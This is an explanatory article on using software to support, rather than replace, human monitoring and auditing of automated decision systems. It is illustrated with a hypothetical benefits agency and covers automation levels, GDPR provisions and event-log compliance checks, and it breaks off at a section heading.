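# Supportive automated compliance: using automation to assist human monitoring and auditing of decision systems

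## What supportive automated compliance is

Supportive automated compliance uses software to help people check whether an organisation's decisions follow the rules. The software collects records, tests them and picks out cases that look wrong. People judge whether those cases broke a rule and are accountable for their judgement. The need is greatest where software also makes the decisions, because a program can decide far more cases than any staff could read.

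Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 100,000 claims a month, and 1,000 of those decisions break a rule. Some count income that the law exempts, and others stop a payment without giving the claimant the required notice. Nobody at the agency knows which decisions are the bad ones. If a trained person needs twenty minutes to review a claim properly, reviewing all of them would take about 33,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. A random sample of 500 claims would take only about 170 hours and should turn up about five violations, since one decision in every hundred is bad. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the software breaks a rule, but about 995 violations would remain unidentified.

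So the agency writes automatic checks, each of which tests whether a decision, or a set of decisions, meets a requirement. For example, a check might test whether the notice went out at least fourteen days before the payment stopped. When a claim fails the test, the check raises a flag, which signals that a person should look at the case. That person, the reviewer, decides whether the decision broke a rule.

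Suppose the checks flag 4,000 of the 100,000 claims, including 800 of the 1,000 real violations. The other 3,200 flagged claims broke no rule, so those flags are false alarms. The 200 unflagged violations are misses, and so is any violation that a reviewer examines but fails to recognise. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are real violations, which is 800 out of 4,000, or 20 per cent. Recall is the share of real violations that the process finds, which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 per cent, if the reviewers recognise all 800. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a check that never flagged anything would still classify 99 per cent of the claims correctly.

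### Decision systems and compliance

A decision system is software, together with the procedures around it, that makes or recommends decisions about people or transactions. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) adopts a similarly broad definition from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, which covers the decision-making model, the code that implements it, its input data and the whole environment in which people use it. The paper is mainly about self-learning systems, including those that only make recommendations and leave the final decision to a human operator. A simple rule-based benefits program raises the same compliance questions.

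They draw the boundary so wide because most serious errors in such systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes, yet people look for a broken part when something malfunctions. The agency's program might apply an income threshold correctly every time but still use last year's figure because nobody was responsible for updating it. Someone who examined only the code would miss the error.

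ISO's *Compliance management systems* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, describes compliance as both an ongoing process and the outcome of an organisation meeting its obligations. Those obligations include statutes, regulatory requirements, industry codes and the organisation's own standards, so an agency that promises fourteen days' notice where the law asks for seven can fall short of its obligations without doing anything illegal. One claimant's file shows whether she got her notice, but it takes thousands of files to show whether the software refuses disabled applicants more often than it should, so some checks test sets of decisions. According to ISO, courts in a number of jurisdictions have considered an organisation's compliance system when setting penalties, so the organisation also has to be able to show what it did.

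### Monitoring and audit

Monitoring means checking decisions continuously, or at short intervals, while the system runs. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, describes automated monitoring as a way to catch drift, a change in how a deployed system behaves, as early as possible. At the agency, a weekly count might show that refusals rose from 12 to 19 per cent after a software update. Someone would then know where to look, though the count would not establish that any refusal was wrong. The primer also warns that automated monitoring can lead an organisation to lose its human oversight or the skills of its professional checkers.

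*Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025), a literature review of monitoring in business processes, found that existing approaches are largely tool-assisted rather than fully automated. People always write the model of what a process should look like by hand, and they seldom validate it. The human work in those projects is mostly turning regulations into something a computer can test, which is different from deliberately keeping people in charge of the findings.

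An audit is a bounded examination of a system against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed finding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather evidence and evaluate objectively how far it meets the criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list statutory and regulatory requirements, the organisation's own policies and the requirements of management standards among the possible criteria. An audit of the benefits agency might test the claims decided from January to March against the notice rule and the income rule, and close with a signed report in May. Monitoring continues throughout and has no closing date. Its records can serve the auditors as evidence, but even records that show no problems are not an audit finding.

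Audits also differ in whom they serve. In an internal audit, which ISO calls a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. External audits are either second-party or third-party. In a second-party audit, an organisation examines a supplier, or another interested party examines the organisation. For example, the benefits agency might audit the company that wrote its claims software. Third-party audits include certification and the audits that statutes or regulators require. An audit by an outside firm is not necessarily external, since under NIST's definition the firm can conduct an internal audit on the organisation's behalf.

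Internal auditors still need independence. Mökander and colleagues write about audits against ethical principles rather than legal requirements, but their account of the roles also applies here. The auditor may work inside a large organisation, provided that the audit runs outside the regular chain of command. This lowers the risk of collusion and keeps responsibilities clear. Management remains responsible for the system. The auditor verifies management's claims about it and makes sure that enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a person affected by a decision. The head of claims processing at the agency therefore cannot sign the audit of claims processing. Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to evaluate a system's outputs continuously, which is monitoring. Writers often use "auditing" and "monitoring" loosely.

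### Substitutive and supportive automation

Software can assist the people who monitor and audit decision systems, or it can replace them. The terms for these roles come from a debate about lawyers. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2019) calls legal automation substitutive when its designers mean it to replace attorneys, and complementary when it assists them, as search engines and word processors do. He borrows the terms from economics, where a complement makes another good more valuable and a substitute replaces it. In one of his examples, cruise control and a blind-spot warning make a truck driver's job easier, while a self-driving truck eliminates it.

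Pasquale's example of substitution in enforcement is the red-light camera, which he calls a version of "robotic law enforcement". It needs only simple rules. Anyone who owns a car that passes under a red light pays a fixed fine and may lose their licence, and nobody has to exercise judgment between the event and the penalty. The rule can penalise the wrong person, because the owner may not have been driving. Pasquale considers adding sharper cameras and facial recognition to fix this, and he imagines motorists submitting excuses, such as a medical emergency, through an app. His most extreme case is a hypothetical fine that the motorist cannot appeal and that the system deducts from her bank account. He calls this pure automation of law, although even then human responsibility would pass from regulators and judges to the people who wrote the code rather than disappear.

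The benefits agency could use its notice check in either a substitutive or a supportive arrangement. The test can be identical in both, but they differ in what happens after it flags a claim. In a substitutive arrangement, when the check finds that a payment stopped without fourteen days' notice, it records a violation, reverses the decision and closes the case. In a supportive arrangement, it sends the claim to a reviewer with the letter log and the text of the rule. The reviewer may discover that the claimant had asked for the payment to stop, in which case no notice was due.

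The word "supportive" comes from *Demystifying Legal Automation*, a July 2020 white paper by Immuta that openly builds on Pasquale. Immuta sells data-policy software that, according to its product page, *Data Access Governance*, lets customers write rules about who may see which data, enforce them in real time and produce reports for auditors. The company therefore had a commercial interest in describing a good kind of automation that its customers could buy, but the paper's definitions are more exact than most.

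Immuta defines supportive legal automation as an approach that aims to reduce human intervention while ensuring that a person with relevant legal expertise is properly informed before deciding, is in charge of the decision and is answerable for it. It also defines a narrower term for compliance work, "compliance automation", in which the legal expert is again informed beforehand and in charge, and can make decisions that are executable, traceable and contestable. Only the broader definition uses the word "answerable", but the two definitions are plainly meant to go together.

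The agency's reviewer is not informed before deciding if she learns of violations from a monthly summary after the software has settled them. She is not in charge if she can comment on a flag but cannot dismiss it. She is answerable if she has to explain the finding when someone asks, though Immuta expects the legal liability to shift in most cases to the organisation she represents. A decision is executable when it takes effect through the organisation's controls. Immuta complains that a lawyer's advice usually passes through several teams, each of which reinterprets it before anything happens, so "anonymise where possible" becomes a list of techniques and then a different rule for every project. A decision is traceable when a later reader can find out who made it and why. To be contestable, it must have an owner who gives reasons for it, and it must be possible to change, for instance by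 adding an exception.

The phrase "supportive automated compliance" has no settled use. Immuta does not use it, and other writers have their own terms for similar ideas. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examined twelve public tools that help developers find out what the European Union's AI law requires of them, uses both "compliance-support tools" and "automated compliance tools" within a few lines. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps between regulations and a company's internal policies, and its developers call it a decision-support tool. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) sets out a research programme with the opposite aim, to develop algorithms that judge compliance themselves. "Compliance automation" is the least reliable label. Immuta concedes that most people take it to mean any tool that simplifies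 compliance procedures, so a product sold under that name may or may not leave a person in charge.

Even with the conditions spelled out, it can be hard to tell which kind of automation a system uses, because "in charge" doesn't specify what the person is in charge of. Immuta's white paper proposes a rule that automatically terminates a data project if the team has not documented certain risks. Immuta considers this supportive because lawyers help write the rule and can change it. But no lawyer reviews the particular project before the software shuts it down, so the rule affects the people on that project much as the camera affects the motorist. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) describes a similar but more extreme proposal, in which a few human policymakers set the goals while a model writes and applies the rules, with little chance of appeal. The paper counts this as a form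 of replacement, even though a human remains in the loop.

It seems clearest to classify automation as supportive or substitutive separately for each compliance judgement. Automation is supportive when it informs or equips a person who stays in charge of the judgement and answerable for it, and substitutive when it makes or enforces the judgement itself. The benefits agency's automation could then be supportive in deciding what the notice rule means, with a legal officer approving the wording of the check, but substitutive in deciding whether a particular claim broke the rule.

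Practice can also shift from one kind to the other without any change to the software. *ComplianceNLP* requires human review of every high-severity finding and warns against using the system as the sole basis for a compliance decision. It reports that during one phase of deployment, 34 per cent of analysts, though formally in charge throughout, at first accepted the system's outputs without verifying them independently. The figure fell to 12 per cent after the developers introduced weekly calibration exercises and a display of the system's confidence scores.

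## Dividing the work between machine and person

An organisation that wants to know whether its automation is supportive first has to know which judgements its compliance work contains. Checking decisions against a rule takes eight steps, and software can do a different share of each. For the benefits agency's notice rule, the steps look like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can do it |
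|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the rule | The statute, official guidance, the agency's own promises | A written reading: fourteen days, counting from posting | A person with legal expertise; software can find the texts |
| Specify a test | The written reading and a description of the agency's data | A check with exact conditions | A lawyer and an engineer together; software can draft it |
| Gather evidence | Claim files, letter log, payment records | One record per claim | Mostly software; people for paper files and phone calls |
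| Run the test | The records and the check | A pass or a flag for each claim | Software |
| Select cases | The flags and the reviewers' available hours | A list of claims to read | A person or software |
| Judge the cases | The evidence on one claim, and the rule | A finding, with reasons | A person or software |
| Order a remedy | The finding | An instruction, such as restoring the payment | A person or software |
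| Sign | The findings and the evidence for them | A finding that someone answers for | A person |

The agency interprets a rule and specifies its test once, then repeats the later steps every month, so a mistake in interpreting the rule affects all 100,000 claims. If the lawyer counts the fourteen days from posting but the law requires counting from delivery, the check will pass letters that gave claimants only twelve days' notice. Turning a rule into a test involves many such choices.

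How much software can do depends partly on the rule. In *Four Futures of Legal Automation*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2015) expected software to take over simple legal tasks such as coding documents, but thought open-ended laws, unusual facts and conflicting rights would remain hard to automate for a long time. In predictive coding, for example, a reviewer rates how useful some documents are to a lawsuit and the software finds similar ones, which they say can cut the time spent gathering evidence by 75 per cent. They wrote before today's language models, which can at least attempt the harder tasks. Their other point is less dated. They argued that a legislature can make a hard case easy to automate by removing the right that made it hard. For example, if claimants can no longer plead hardship when a payment is stopped, nobody has to weigh their circumstances and the software may only need to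 compare two dates.

Selecting cases determines which ones get a human judgement at all. The Dutch tax administration and its benefits office do this on a large scale. According to Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), a legal opinion from the firm that acts as the Dutch State Advocate, software separates the tax returns and benefit applications that may need a manual check from those that the system can settle by itself. It applies a large number of selection rules. One checks for high deductions relative to income, and another uses earlier corrections, fines, payment behaviour and whether many people share one registered address. The division of labour is similar to that in the benefits agency example, although this software checks what citizens declared and the agency checks its own decisions.

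A person has to sign because a signature commits someone to answer for the finding. Project managers separate doing a task from answering for it in a RACI table, which lists who is responsible for the work, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. In Immuta's example, a data scientist writes the description of a project, but its business sponsor is accountable for it. Software can take over the "responsible" role for any task in such a table, as long as a person remains accountable.

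### The four functions and the levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, introduced a widely used vocabulary for describing how work is divided between people and machines. They used a simplified account of how people process information to derive four functions that a machine can take over. Information acquisition collects and registers data. Information analysis draws inferences from the data, such as comparisons or predictions. Decision selection chooses among courses of action, and action implementation carries out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single rating of how automated a system is provides little information.

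For decision selection they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a narrower set at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for anyone. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if the program determines that it should. At level 10 the person has no part.

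At the benefits agency, gathering evidence is information acquisition, running the test is information analysis, and judging a claim is decision selection. Ordering a remedy combines two functions, since someone has to choose the remedy before the payment system can carry it out. Interpreting the rule and specifying the test are also decision selection, but these decisions cover a whole class of claims in advance. Signing has no counterpart in the model, which describes who does the work but not who is accountable for it.

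Selecting cases is easy to misclassify. Giving each claim a risk score is analysis, but reading only the claims above a certain score is a decision, because it changes what happens to the claims above and below that score.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a division of work mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious bad outcomes would be. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A reviewer who used to open the paper file and now sees a one-line record has less to read but has to know what the record leaves out.

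The model is more useful for describing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, write that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance.

### The Inspector and the Mechanic

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane propose a design that could automate nearly every step after a rule is written in testable form. An Inspector checks whether an AI system complies with a regulation, and a Mechanic repairs the system if it does not. The design examines whole AI systems rather than individual decisions about people, but the same division would also work for those decisions.

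The Inspector needs current information about everything that bears on compliance, including the system's intended use. Some of it will come from untrusted outside suppliers, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying their information without direct access to it is still an open problem. When the Inspector finds a defect, a verdict of "non-compliant" or a single score is not enough, because neither shows the Mechanic where to start. If the training data contain too many errors, for example, the Inspector should identify the dataset and the provision of the EU's AI law that it violates.

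The Mechanic then chooses a tool, for example to delete corrupted data or retrain the model, and produces an altered system that is ready for immediate use. The Inspector runs again, and the loop repeats until the Inspector finds no defect. If the loop does not end, the algorithm that controls both parts can pause the AI system.

Marino and Lane note that the Inspector and the Mechanic are also useful separately. Without a Mechanic, the Inspector can alert human assessors to defects, which is supportive provided the assessors can reject the diagnosis. The software gathers and analyses the evidence and proposes a finding, while a person decides whether the finding is right and what to do about it. The detail that the Mechanic needs would help assessors too, since they can check a named dataset against a named provision but can do little with a score of 62 out of 100. The Mechanic can likewise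 repair defects that people have diagnosed, which automates the repair and leaves the judgement to people.

The full loop is substitutive because the Inspector's first finding starts the repair and its later finding ends it, with no human judgement in between. Marino and Lane intend this because they want defects repaired before they cause harm, and they write that having a person test or deploy the repaired system "nibbles away" at that advantage. They also suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic. This would provide an external check on the developer, but the compliance judgement would still be automatic unless someone at the auditor or regulator reviewed the findings.

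### Three cases at the boundary

Most arrangements are harder to classify than these two. One example is Immuta's rule that automatically ends a data project with undocumented risks. In the white paper, legal staff also regularly review the documentation and can cut off a project's access to data if its results are unacceptable. The automatic rule treats a missing document as a violation and imposes the penalty, even if the document is in the wrong folder or the only person who could write it is ill. This goes beyond checking whether the document exists, which arguably requires no legal judgement. The rule is therefore at level 7 or above, and is substitutive for each project it ends.

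According to Pels Rijcken, when an application lacks essential information, the Dutch authorities' software instead sends a letter asking for it. No person takes part in that either, but asking for information leaves the compliance judgement open. Immuta's rule could do the same and refer teams that don't answer to a lawyer. Giving the lawyer five days to veto each termination, as at level 6, would be a weaker safeguard, because the termination would go ahead whether the lawyer agreed with it or never looked at it.

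A ranked queue can also take judgements away from people, even if no rule requires it. Suppose the benefits agency ranks its 4,000 flagged claims by how likely they are to be violations and has five reviewers. Each works 160 hours a month and spends twenty minutes on a claim, so they read 2,400 claims and leave 1,600 unread. Even if the ranking is good, perhaps only 600 of the 800 flagged violations are among the claims they read. Recall then falls from 80 to 60 per cent, although the checks flagged the same number of violations. If two reviewers are away next month, the other three will read only the first 1,440 claims.

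The arrangement supports human judgement for the claims that reviewers reach. The rest are formally waiting for review, but the ranking and the staffing level determine that the original decisions stand. The Dutch tax administration openly applies such a cut-off. When the first selection produces more returns than officials can check, a further automatic selection takes account of the backlog and the available capacity. A manager at the benefits agency could set a similar cut-off herself, sign for it and order a review of a sample of the claims below it. She would then be answerable for the policy, but nobody would have judged the claims left out of the sample.

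When the tool writes the finding in advance, a person handles every case but may contribute nothing. For example, the tool might send the reviewer a finding that the agency broke the rule because it posted the notice nine days before the payment stopped, with a button to sign it. Formally this is level 5, because nothing happens until she approves. Whether she is in charge depends on what she does before she signs.

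European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Zwenne (2022) quotes the official guidelines, which exempt a decision from this category if a person reviews the machine's recommendation and considers other factors. He adds that the human involvement must be more than symbolic. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a privacy think tank, likewise concluded from case law that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement.

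Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice from the Dutch data protection authority to the finance ministry, cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that a credit score is in effect decisive if a bank almost always follows it. The authority also says an official's involvement is meaningful only if she knows how the automated process works, understands how it shapes the final decision, and can assess whether the software was right to select the case. In a later letter, it wrote that the tax administration's answers to questions from March 2025 made it seriously wonder whether the selection tools met the authority's conditions in practice.

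A careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate tool, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped examining cases. At the benefits agency, however, only 20 per cent of the flags are real violations, so a careful reviewer would reject about four draft findings in five. A reviewer who signs nearly all of them can't be examining them properly. Time records would also show this, because reviewing 4,000 claims takes about 1,330 hours, while signing them at thirty seconds each takes about 33 hours.

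A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state if they are passive. The benefits agency could apply this by having the reviewer look up both dates in the letter log before the draft finding appears. Time pressure or automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence) could still lead her to sign without examining the claim. Her signature would then hide the fact that the tool had made the judgement.

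### The case that no person sees

The benefits agency's checks pass 96,000 of the 100,000 claims, and 200 of those passes are misses. Suppose one of them concerns a woman whose payments stopped nine days after the agency posted her notice. The letter log recorded the date a clerk drafted the letter, a week before it was posted, so the check counts sixteen days and passes the claim. No reviewer sees it, and the woman loses five days of payments she should have received.

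At this stage, the software alone decided whether to flag her claim or pass it. A flag would have sent the claim to a reviewer, who could have compared the log with the postmark and ordered a repayment. Because the software passed the claim, it did not go to a reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the word "decision" broadly enough to cover this, since it includes any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It also points out that software which marks 1 per cent of applications as risky has profiled the other 99 per cent as low-risk.

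This does not mean that a person has to look at every pass. In the authority's view, not selecting a tax return for a manual check has no legal or significant practical effect of its own. The legal effect comes from the automatic tax assessment that follows, which the authority treats as a separate decision. Calling a pass a machine decision identifies what made it but does not settle whether the law permits it.

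The same tool can therefore operate at two levels of automation. When it flags a claim, it operates at level 4, because it suggests a violation and the reviewer decides. When it passes a claim, it operates at level 9, because the program determines whether a person hears about the claim. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on how European data protection law applies to multi-stage processes, also notes that a process can fully automate decisions about some people even though its human input is generally adequate.

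Marino and Lane's Inspector has this property even when it reports to people. If it finds that a system complies, it need only return an empty value. They call a wrong pass a "false positive" because they count compliance as the positive result, but auditors of decisions would call it a miss. They consider it the more serious error, since the Mechanic then leaves the defect in place. A human assessor in the Mechanic's position would do the same, having received nothing to act on.

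Even without the tool, the agency could never review all 100,000 claims, but a random sample of 500 would have given every claim, including the woman's, the same one-in-200 chance of a review. Once the agency reads only flagged claims, hers has no chance because the check did not flag it.

A legal officer approved the check, knowing that reviewers would not see the passes. She is in charge of the rule, just as Immuta's lawyers are in charge of theirs, but she knows nothing about this claim and has no chance to overrule the result. So no one met Immuta's requirement of being both informed beforehand and in charge.

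The agency can hardly avoid such decisions, because it doesn't have the staff to read 96,000 passed claims. It can review a random sample of 500, which should turn up roughly one violation. For the other 95,500, the check's result will be the only compliance judgement unless someone complains. The agency should therefore keep a record of each pass that includes the version of the check, the evidence it used and the name of the person who is responsible for it. If the woman complains, the agency will need that record to explain a decision that none of its staff saw.

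## Turning requirements into automatic checks

An automatic check is the only compliance assessment that most of the benefits agency's claims will receive. Its quality depends on how much of the legal requirement lawyers and engineers preserve when they turn it into a test.

### Fixed terms and open terms

Suppose the agency must also send written reasons within fourteen days of refusing a claim. A program can test the deadline because the rule consists of an event that starts the clock, an act that must follow and a time limit, and the agency records the dates of both events. A legal officer first has to decide whether the fourteen days include weekends, and whether the clock starts when the software refuses the claim or when the claimant hears about it. The program can then apply her answers to every claim. Checking that the letter gives reasons is harder. The program can confirm that the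 agency sent a letter of the right type, but the letter might say only that the claimant does not qualify.

Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is much harder to test. It requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and it lists four: encrypting and pseudonymising personal data, keeping systems confidential and resilient, restoring access to data after an incident, and regularly testing the measures. But the words "inter alia as appropriate" introduce the list, so an organisation may not need all four measures and may need others. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the purposes of the processing and the risk to people.

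A program can easily confirm that a database is encrypted. But if the agency used that as its test for Article 32, an encrypted database that every employee could access would pass. The result is evidence about security, and someone still has to decide whether the security is sufficient. Immuta, which uses Article 32 as its example, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to argue that the need for such judgment is normal in law. Legal concepts rarely have a closed list of conditions, and the lists they do have tend to end in "etc."

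Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021) argue in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* that a longer list would not solve the problem. Data protection law protects fundamental rights, which organisations and courts have to balance against other interests, so the answer to a legal question is often "yes, but" or "no, but". Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, because a conclusion holds only until an exception defeats it. The legal researcher Tatiana Duarte goes further in a talk summarised by LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. She argues that organisations have to construct the GDPR's norms rather than simply obey them, by working out within legal limits what the norms require of their own processing. If she is right, a check can only test the organisation's own version of the norm.

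Many rules combine fixed and open terms. Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand (2023), in *Legal Requirements Analysis*, work through Article 33 of the GDPR, on personal data breaches. An organisation must report a breach to the supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late report must give reasons for the delay.

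Abualhaija and colleagues express this provision in several notations, and comparing them shows how easily the meaning shifts. In their plain-language version, an organisation must report a breach within 72 hours if the breach is likely to result in a risk, and must give reasons if it reports later. This version omits "without undue delay" and "where feasible", so an organisation that could have reported within an hour but waited three days would pass. It also exempts more breaches. The law requires a report unless a risk is unlikely, whereas this version requires one only if a risk is likely. A breach whose risk nobody can estimate yet must therefore be reported under the law but not under the rule.

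Their version in formal logic keeps the law's wording on risk but joins the two duties with an "or", so the organisation complies if it either reports within 72 hours or gives reasons. A report that arrives after three months with an explanation satisfies the formula but breaks the plain-language rule. Deciding which version is right requires interpreting Article 33, however precise the notation is.

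The same chapter lists some software requirements that engineers might derive from Article 33. One requires the system to email the chief information officer within 72 hours of the breach occurring. Under the article itself, the clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, and the report has to reach the authority. A system that sent the email in the seventy-first hour would meet the software requirement but could leave the officer an hour to write the report. These are simplified teaching examples, and the chapter stresses that engineers need legal experts for this work. A real project could easily alter the legal requirements in the same ways without anyone noticing.

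A program that cannot test an open term such as "undue delay" can still refer cases to a person who can judge them. The agency could have a check flag every breach report that took longer than 72 hours, and also send those that took longer than 24 hours to a reviewer, who would decide whether the delay was undue. The 24-hour threshold would have no legal force and would only determine which reports the reviewer sees.

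Even an accurate translation becomes outdated when the law changes. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues discuss a prototype toy robot that photographs its surroundings to recognise children. In their example, a child can consent to data processing at 15 in France and 13 in Belgium. If programmers write the age into the robot's program, the robot needs new software when it crosses the border. They recommend "softcoding", which means keeping such values in a separate document that both people and programs can read.

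The benefits agency could keep its fourteen-day limit in a file like that, with the date it took effect. If the legislature shortened the limit to ten days from 1 July, the legal officer could add the new value herself, and the check would still allow fourteen days for a refusal on 28 June. Softcoding would also make it easier to notice an income threshold left over from last year. It doesn't help with a term such as "undue delay". Because the file is easy to edit, someone could also loosen a limit quietly, so the agency would need a record of who changed each value and why.

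### Policies, standards and rules

Meaning can also get lost when several teams each do part of the translation, as with the advice to anonymise data. In Immuta's terms, the lawyers' policy becomes a more specific standard, which a data governance team turns into executable rules for each project. The lawyers no longer control what the rules mean, and the governance team may have only the standard to work from.

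In Immuta's example, a data scientist starting a project asks the lawyers how to anonymise the data. The lawyers know what the law requires but cannot judge the techniques, so the question goes back and forth between teams until someone decides, often on wrong technical assumptions. On the next project, the data scientist is tempted to skip anonymisation altogether, even though the policy was supposed to encourage it. Immuta calls this a compliance anti-pattern, which is a habitual but ineffective response to a recurring problem and may defeat the purpose of the requirement.

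Something similar could happen at the benefits agency even if everyone followed instructions. Suppose the policy requires prompt reasons, and the standard sets a limit of fourteen days. The housing team counts from the refusal, while the disability team counts from the day the system prints the refusal letter. If the system prints that letter three days after the refusal, a reasons letter sent sixteen days after the refusal fails the housing team's check but passes the disability team's.

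Immuta wants to replace the three stages with one, in which people with legal and technical expertise write the executable rule together. It borrows three ideas from object-oriented programming. Abstraction means separating the requirements all projects share from those specific to one. Encapsulation means stating each project's essential requirements briefly. Inheritance means a new project takes over the assessments and controls of similar existing projects, so people only have to examine what is different about it.

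At the benefits agency, the housing, disability and childcare programmes would share one check for the reasons letter. Each would also have a short list of its own requirements, such as medical evidence for disability claims. If the agency introduced a heating allowance, the new programme would use the same reasons check, and the lawyers could spend their time on the rules specific to heating.

Inheriting a shared check should save work and remove disagreements between teams, but it also spreads mistakes. If the check counts from the wrong date, every programme makes the same error, and comparing teams' results would not expose it. The agency can at least correct the error everywhere at once. Immuta's white paper supports the layered approach with reasoning and examples but does not measure whether it reduces errors or delays.

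Immuta sorts the risks of a data project by whether they concern the shared infrastructure, the data or the project's purpose. The organisation can assess the infrastructure once, and it can deal with many data problems by removing identifying details and grouping similar projects into families. A project cannot inherit fairness from these shared measures, because fairness depends on the project's purpose and no single control ensures it. For example, the same risk score might be fair when it decides who gets a reminder letter and unfair when it decides whose payments stop.

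For each project, the data scientist and the business sponsor therefore have to document what the model assumes, where it is unreliable and how the whole decision process that uses it affects people. Lawyers review this documentation as the project develops, because the model's limitations can change. Software can remind the team to write the documentation and measure differences between groups, but it cannot carry over a finding of fairness from another project.

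### Checks on single cases

The reasons rule applies to one claim at a time, so a program can test it against an event log, where each entry records a step in a particular case, usually with a time. *Compliance monitoring in business processes* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on tools that do this and sets out a framework of ten functions for comparing them. The functions include handling deadlines, tracking several applications of the same rule within one case, and explaining why a violation happened.

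Each refusal starts a new instance of the reasons rule, with its own deadline. In MobuconEC, one of three tools that Ly and colleagues had developed themselves, an instance is always in one of three states. It is satisfied if the required event happened in time, and violated if it can no longer happen in time. It is pending if the event has not happened but still could. On the morning of 20 March, the agency's log might produce these results:

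| Claim | Refused | Reasons sent | Last day allowed | State on 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 March | 9 March | 15 March | Satisfied |
| 102 | 3 March | None | 17 March | Violated |
| 103 | 12 March | None | 26 March | Pending |
| 104, first refusal | 1 March | 5 March | 15 March | Satisfied |
| 104, second refusal | 15 March | None | 29 March | Pending |

Without the pending state, the check would have to either raise a false alarm on claim 103 or pass it before anyone knew whether the letter would go out. Claim 104 shows why the check has to track each refusal separately. The agency refused the claim, reconsidered it and refused it again. A check that only looked for a reasons letter in the file would find the one from 5 March and pass both refusals.

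If nobody sends a letter for claim 103, the claim becomes a violation on 27 March even though no new event has occurred. The check therefore has to run on a schedule as well as when events arrive. The lack of a triggering event also makes such violations hard to explain. Ly and colleagues note that when a deadline expires, it is generally impossible to isolate the events that caused the violation. The log shows no letter, so a reviewer has to find out why, for example whether the printer failed or a caseworker was ill.

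The agency has a chance to prevent violations while instances are pending. For example, it could send staff a list of refusals that have gone ten days without a letter. Ly and colleagues describe a more sophisticated version for building permits, which officials have to handle within three months. A program compares each open request with earlier ones and predicts how much longer it will take, so that officials can act if it is predicted to miss the deadline.

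Monitoring should also continue after a violation. The claimant in case 102 is still owed an explanation, so the violation can trigger a second rule that requires the agency to send one immediately. Similarly, if an emergency prevents hospital doctors from explaining the risks of a treatment beforehand, they have to document this and explain the risks afterwards. A tool can also measure how serious a violation is. The agency breaks the rule whether it sends a letter one day late or never sends it, but it may want to treat these cases differently when deciding which flags to read.

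No tool in the comparison had every feature. MobuconEC can check deadlines and conditions on data, but it cannot warn users that two rules are about to conflict. The related tool MobuconLTL can detect such conflicts but cannot express a limit of fourteen days. This trade-off exists partly because predicting a conflict requires reasoning about every way the case could continue, and no algorithm can always do this for rules as expressive as MobuconEC's.

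The evidence that these tools work is also limited. Ly and colleagues tested them on logs from a Dutch hospital and a Dutch financial institution. They turned frequent patterns in the first half of each log into rules, then replayed the second half as if the events were arriving live. This showed that the tools could run many kinds of rule on realistic data. But the rules described what staff usually did, which may differ from what the law required, and the researchers acknowledged that they still needed a trial in a working system.

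### Missing log entries

A missing log entry can change the result of a check. If the agency posts the reasons letter but the mail room does not record it, the check reports a violation that did not happen. If the refusal itself is missing from the log, no instance of the rule starts, so the check produces neither a pass nor a flag and misses any claimant who never received reasons.

Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims in a month and sends reasons on time for 9,900 of them. With a complete log, the check flags the other 100, all correctly. If the log is missing 1 per cent of the letters that went out on time, the check flags 99 more claims, and its precision falls from 100 per cent to about 50. Reviewers would soon notice because they would keep finding copies of the letters.

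If the log instead loses 1 per cent of the refusals at random, the check never tests about 100 claims, including roughly one of the 100 violations. The flags it raises are all correct, so it appears to work perfectly. The loss could be much worse if it were not random. For example, caseworkers who refuse claims by telephone might neither log the refusal nor send a letter, and the check would miss all of those violations.

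The agency could reduce the false alarms by adding a fourth state, "no evidence", for claims affected by a known gap, such as a day when the mail system was down. It would also need to compare the log with other records to find incomplete or falsified entries. Ly and colleagues warn more generally that a monitoring tool's results may be meaningless if its users do not properly understand the input data.

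### Checks on groups

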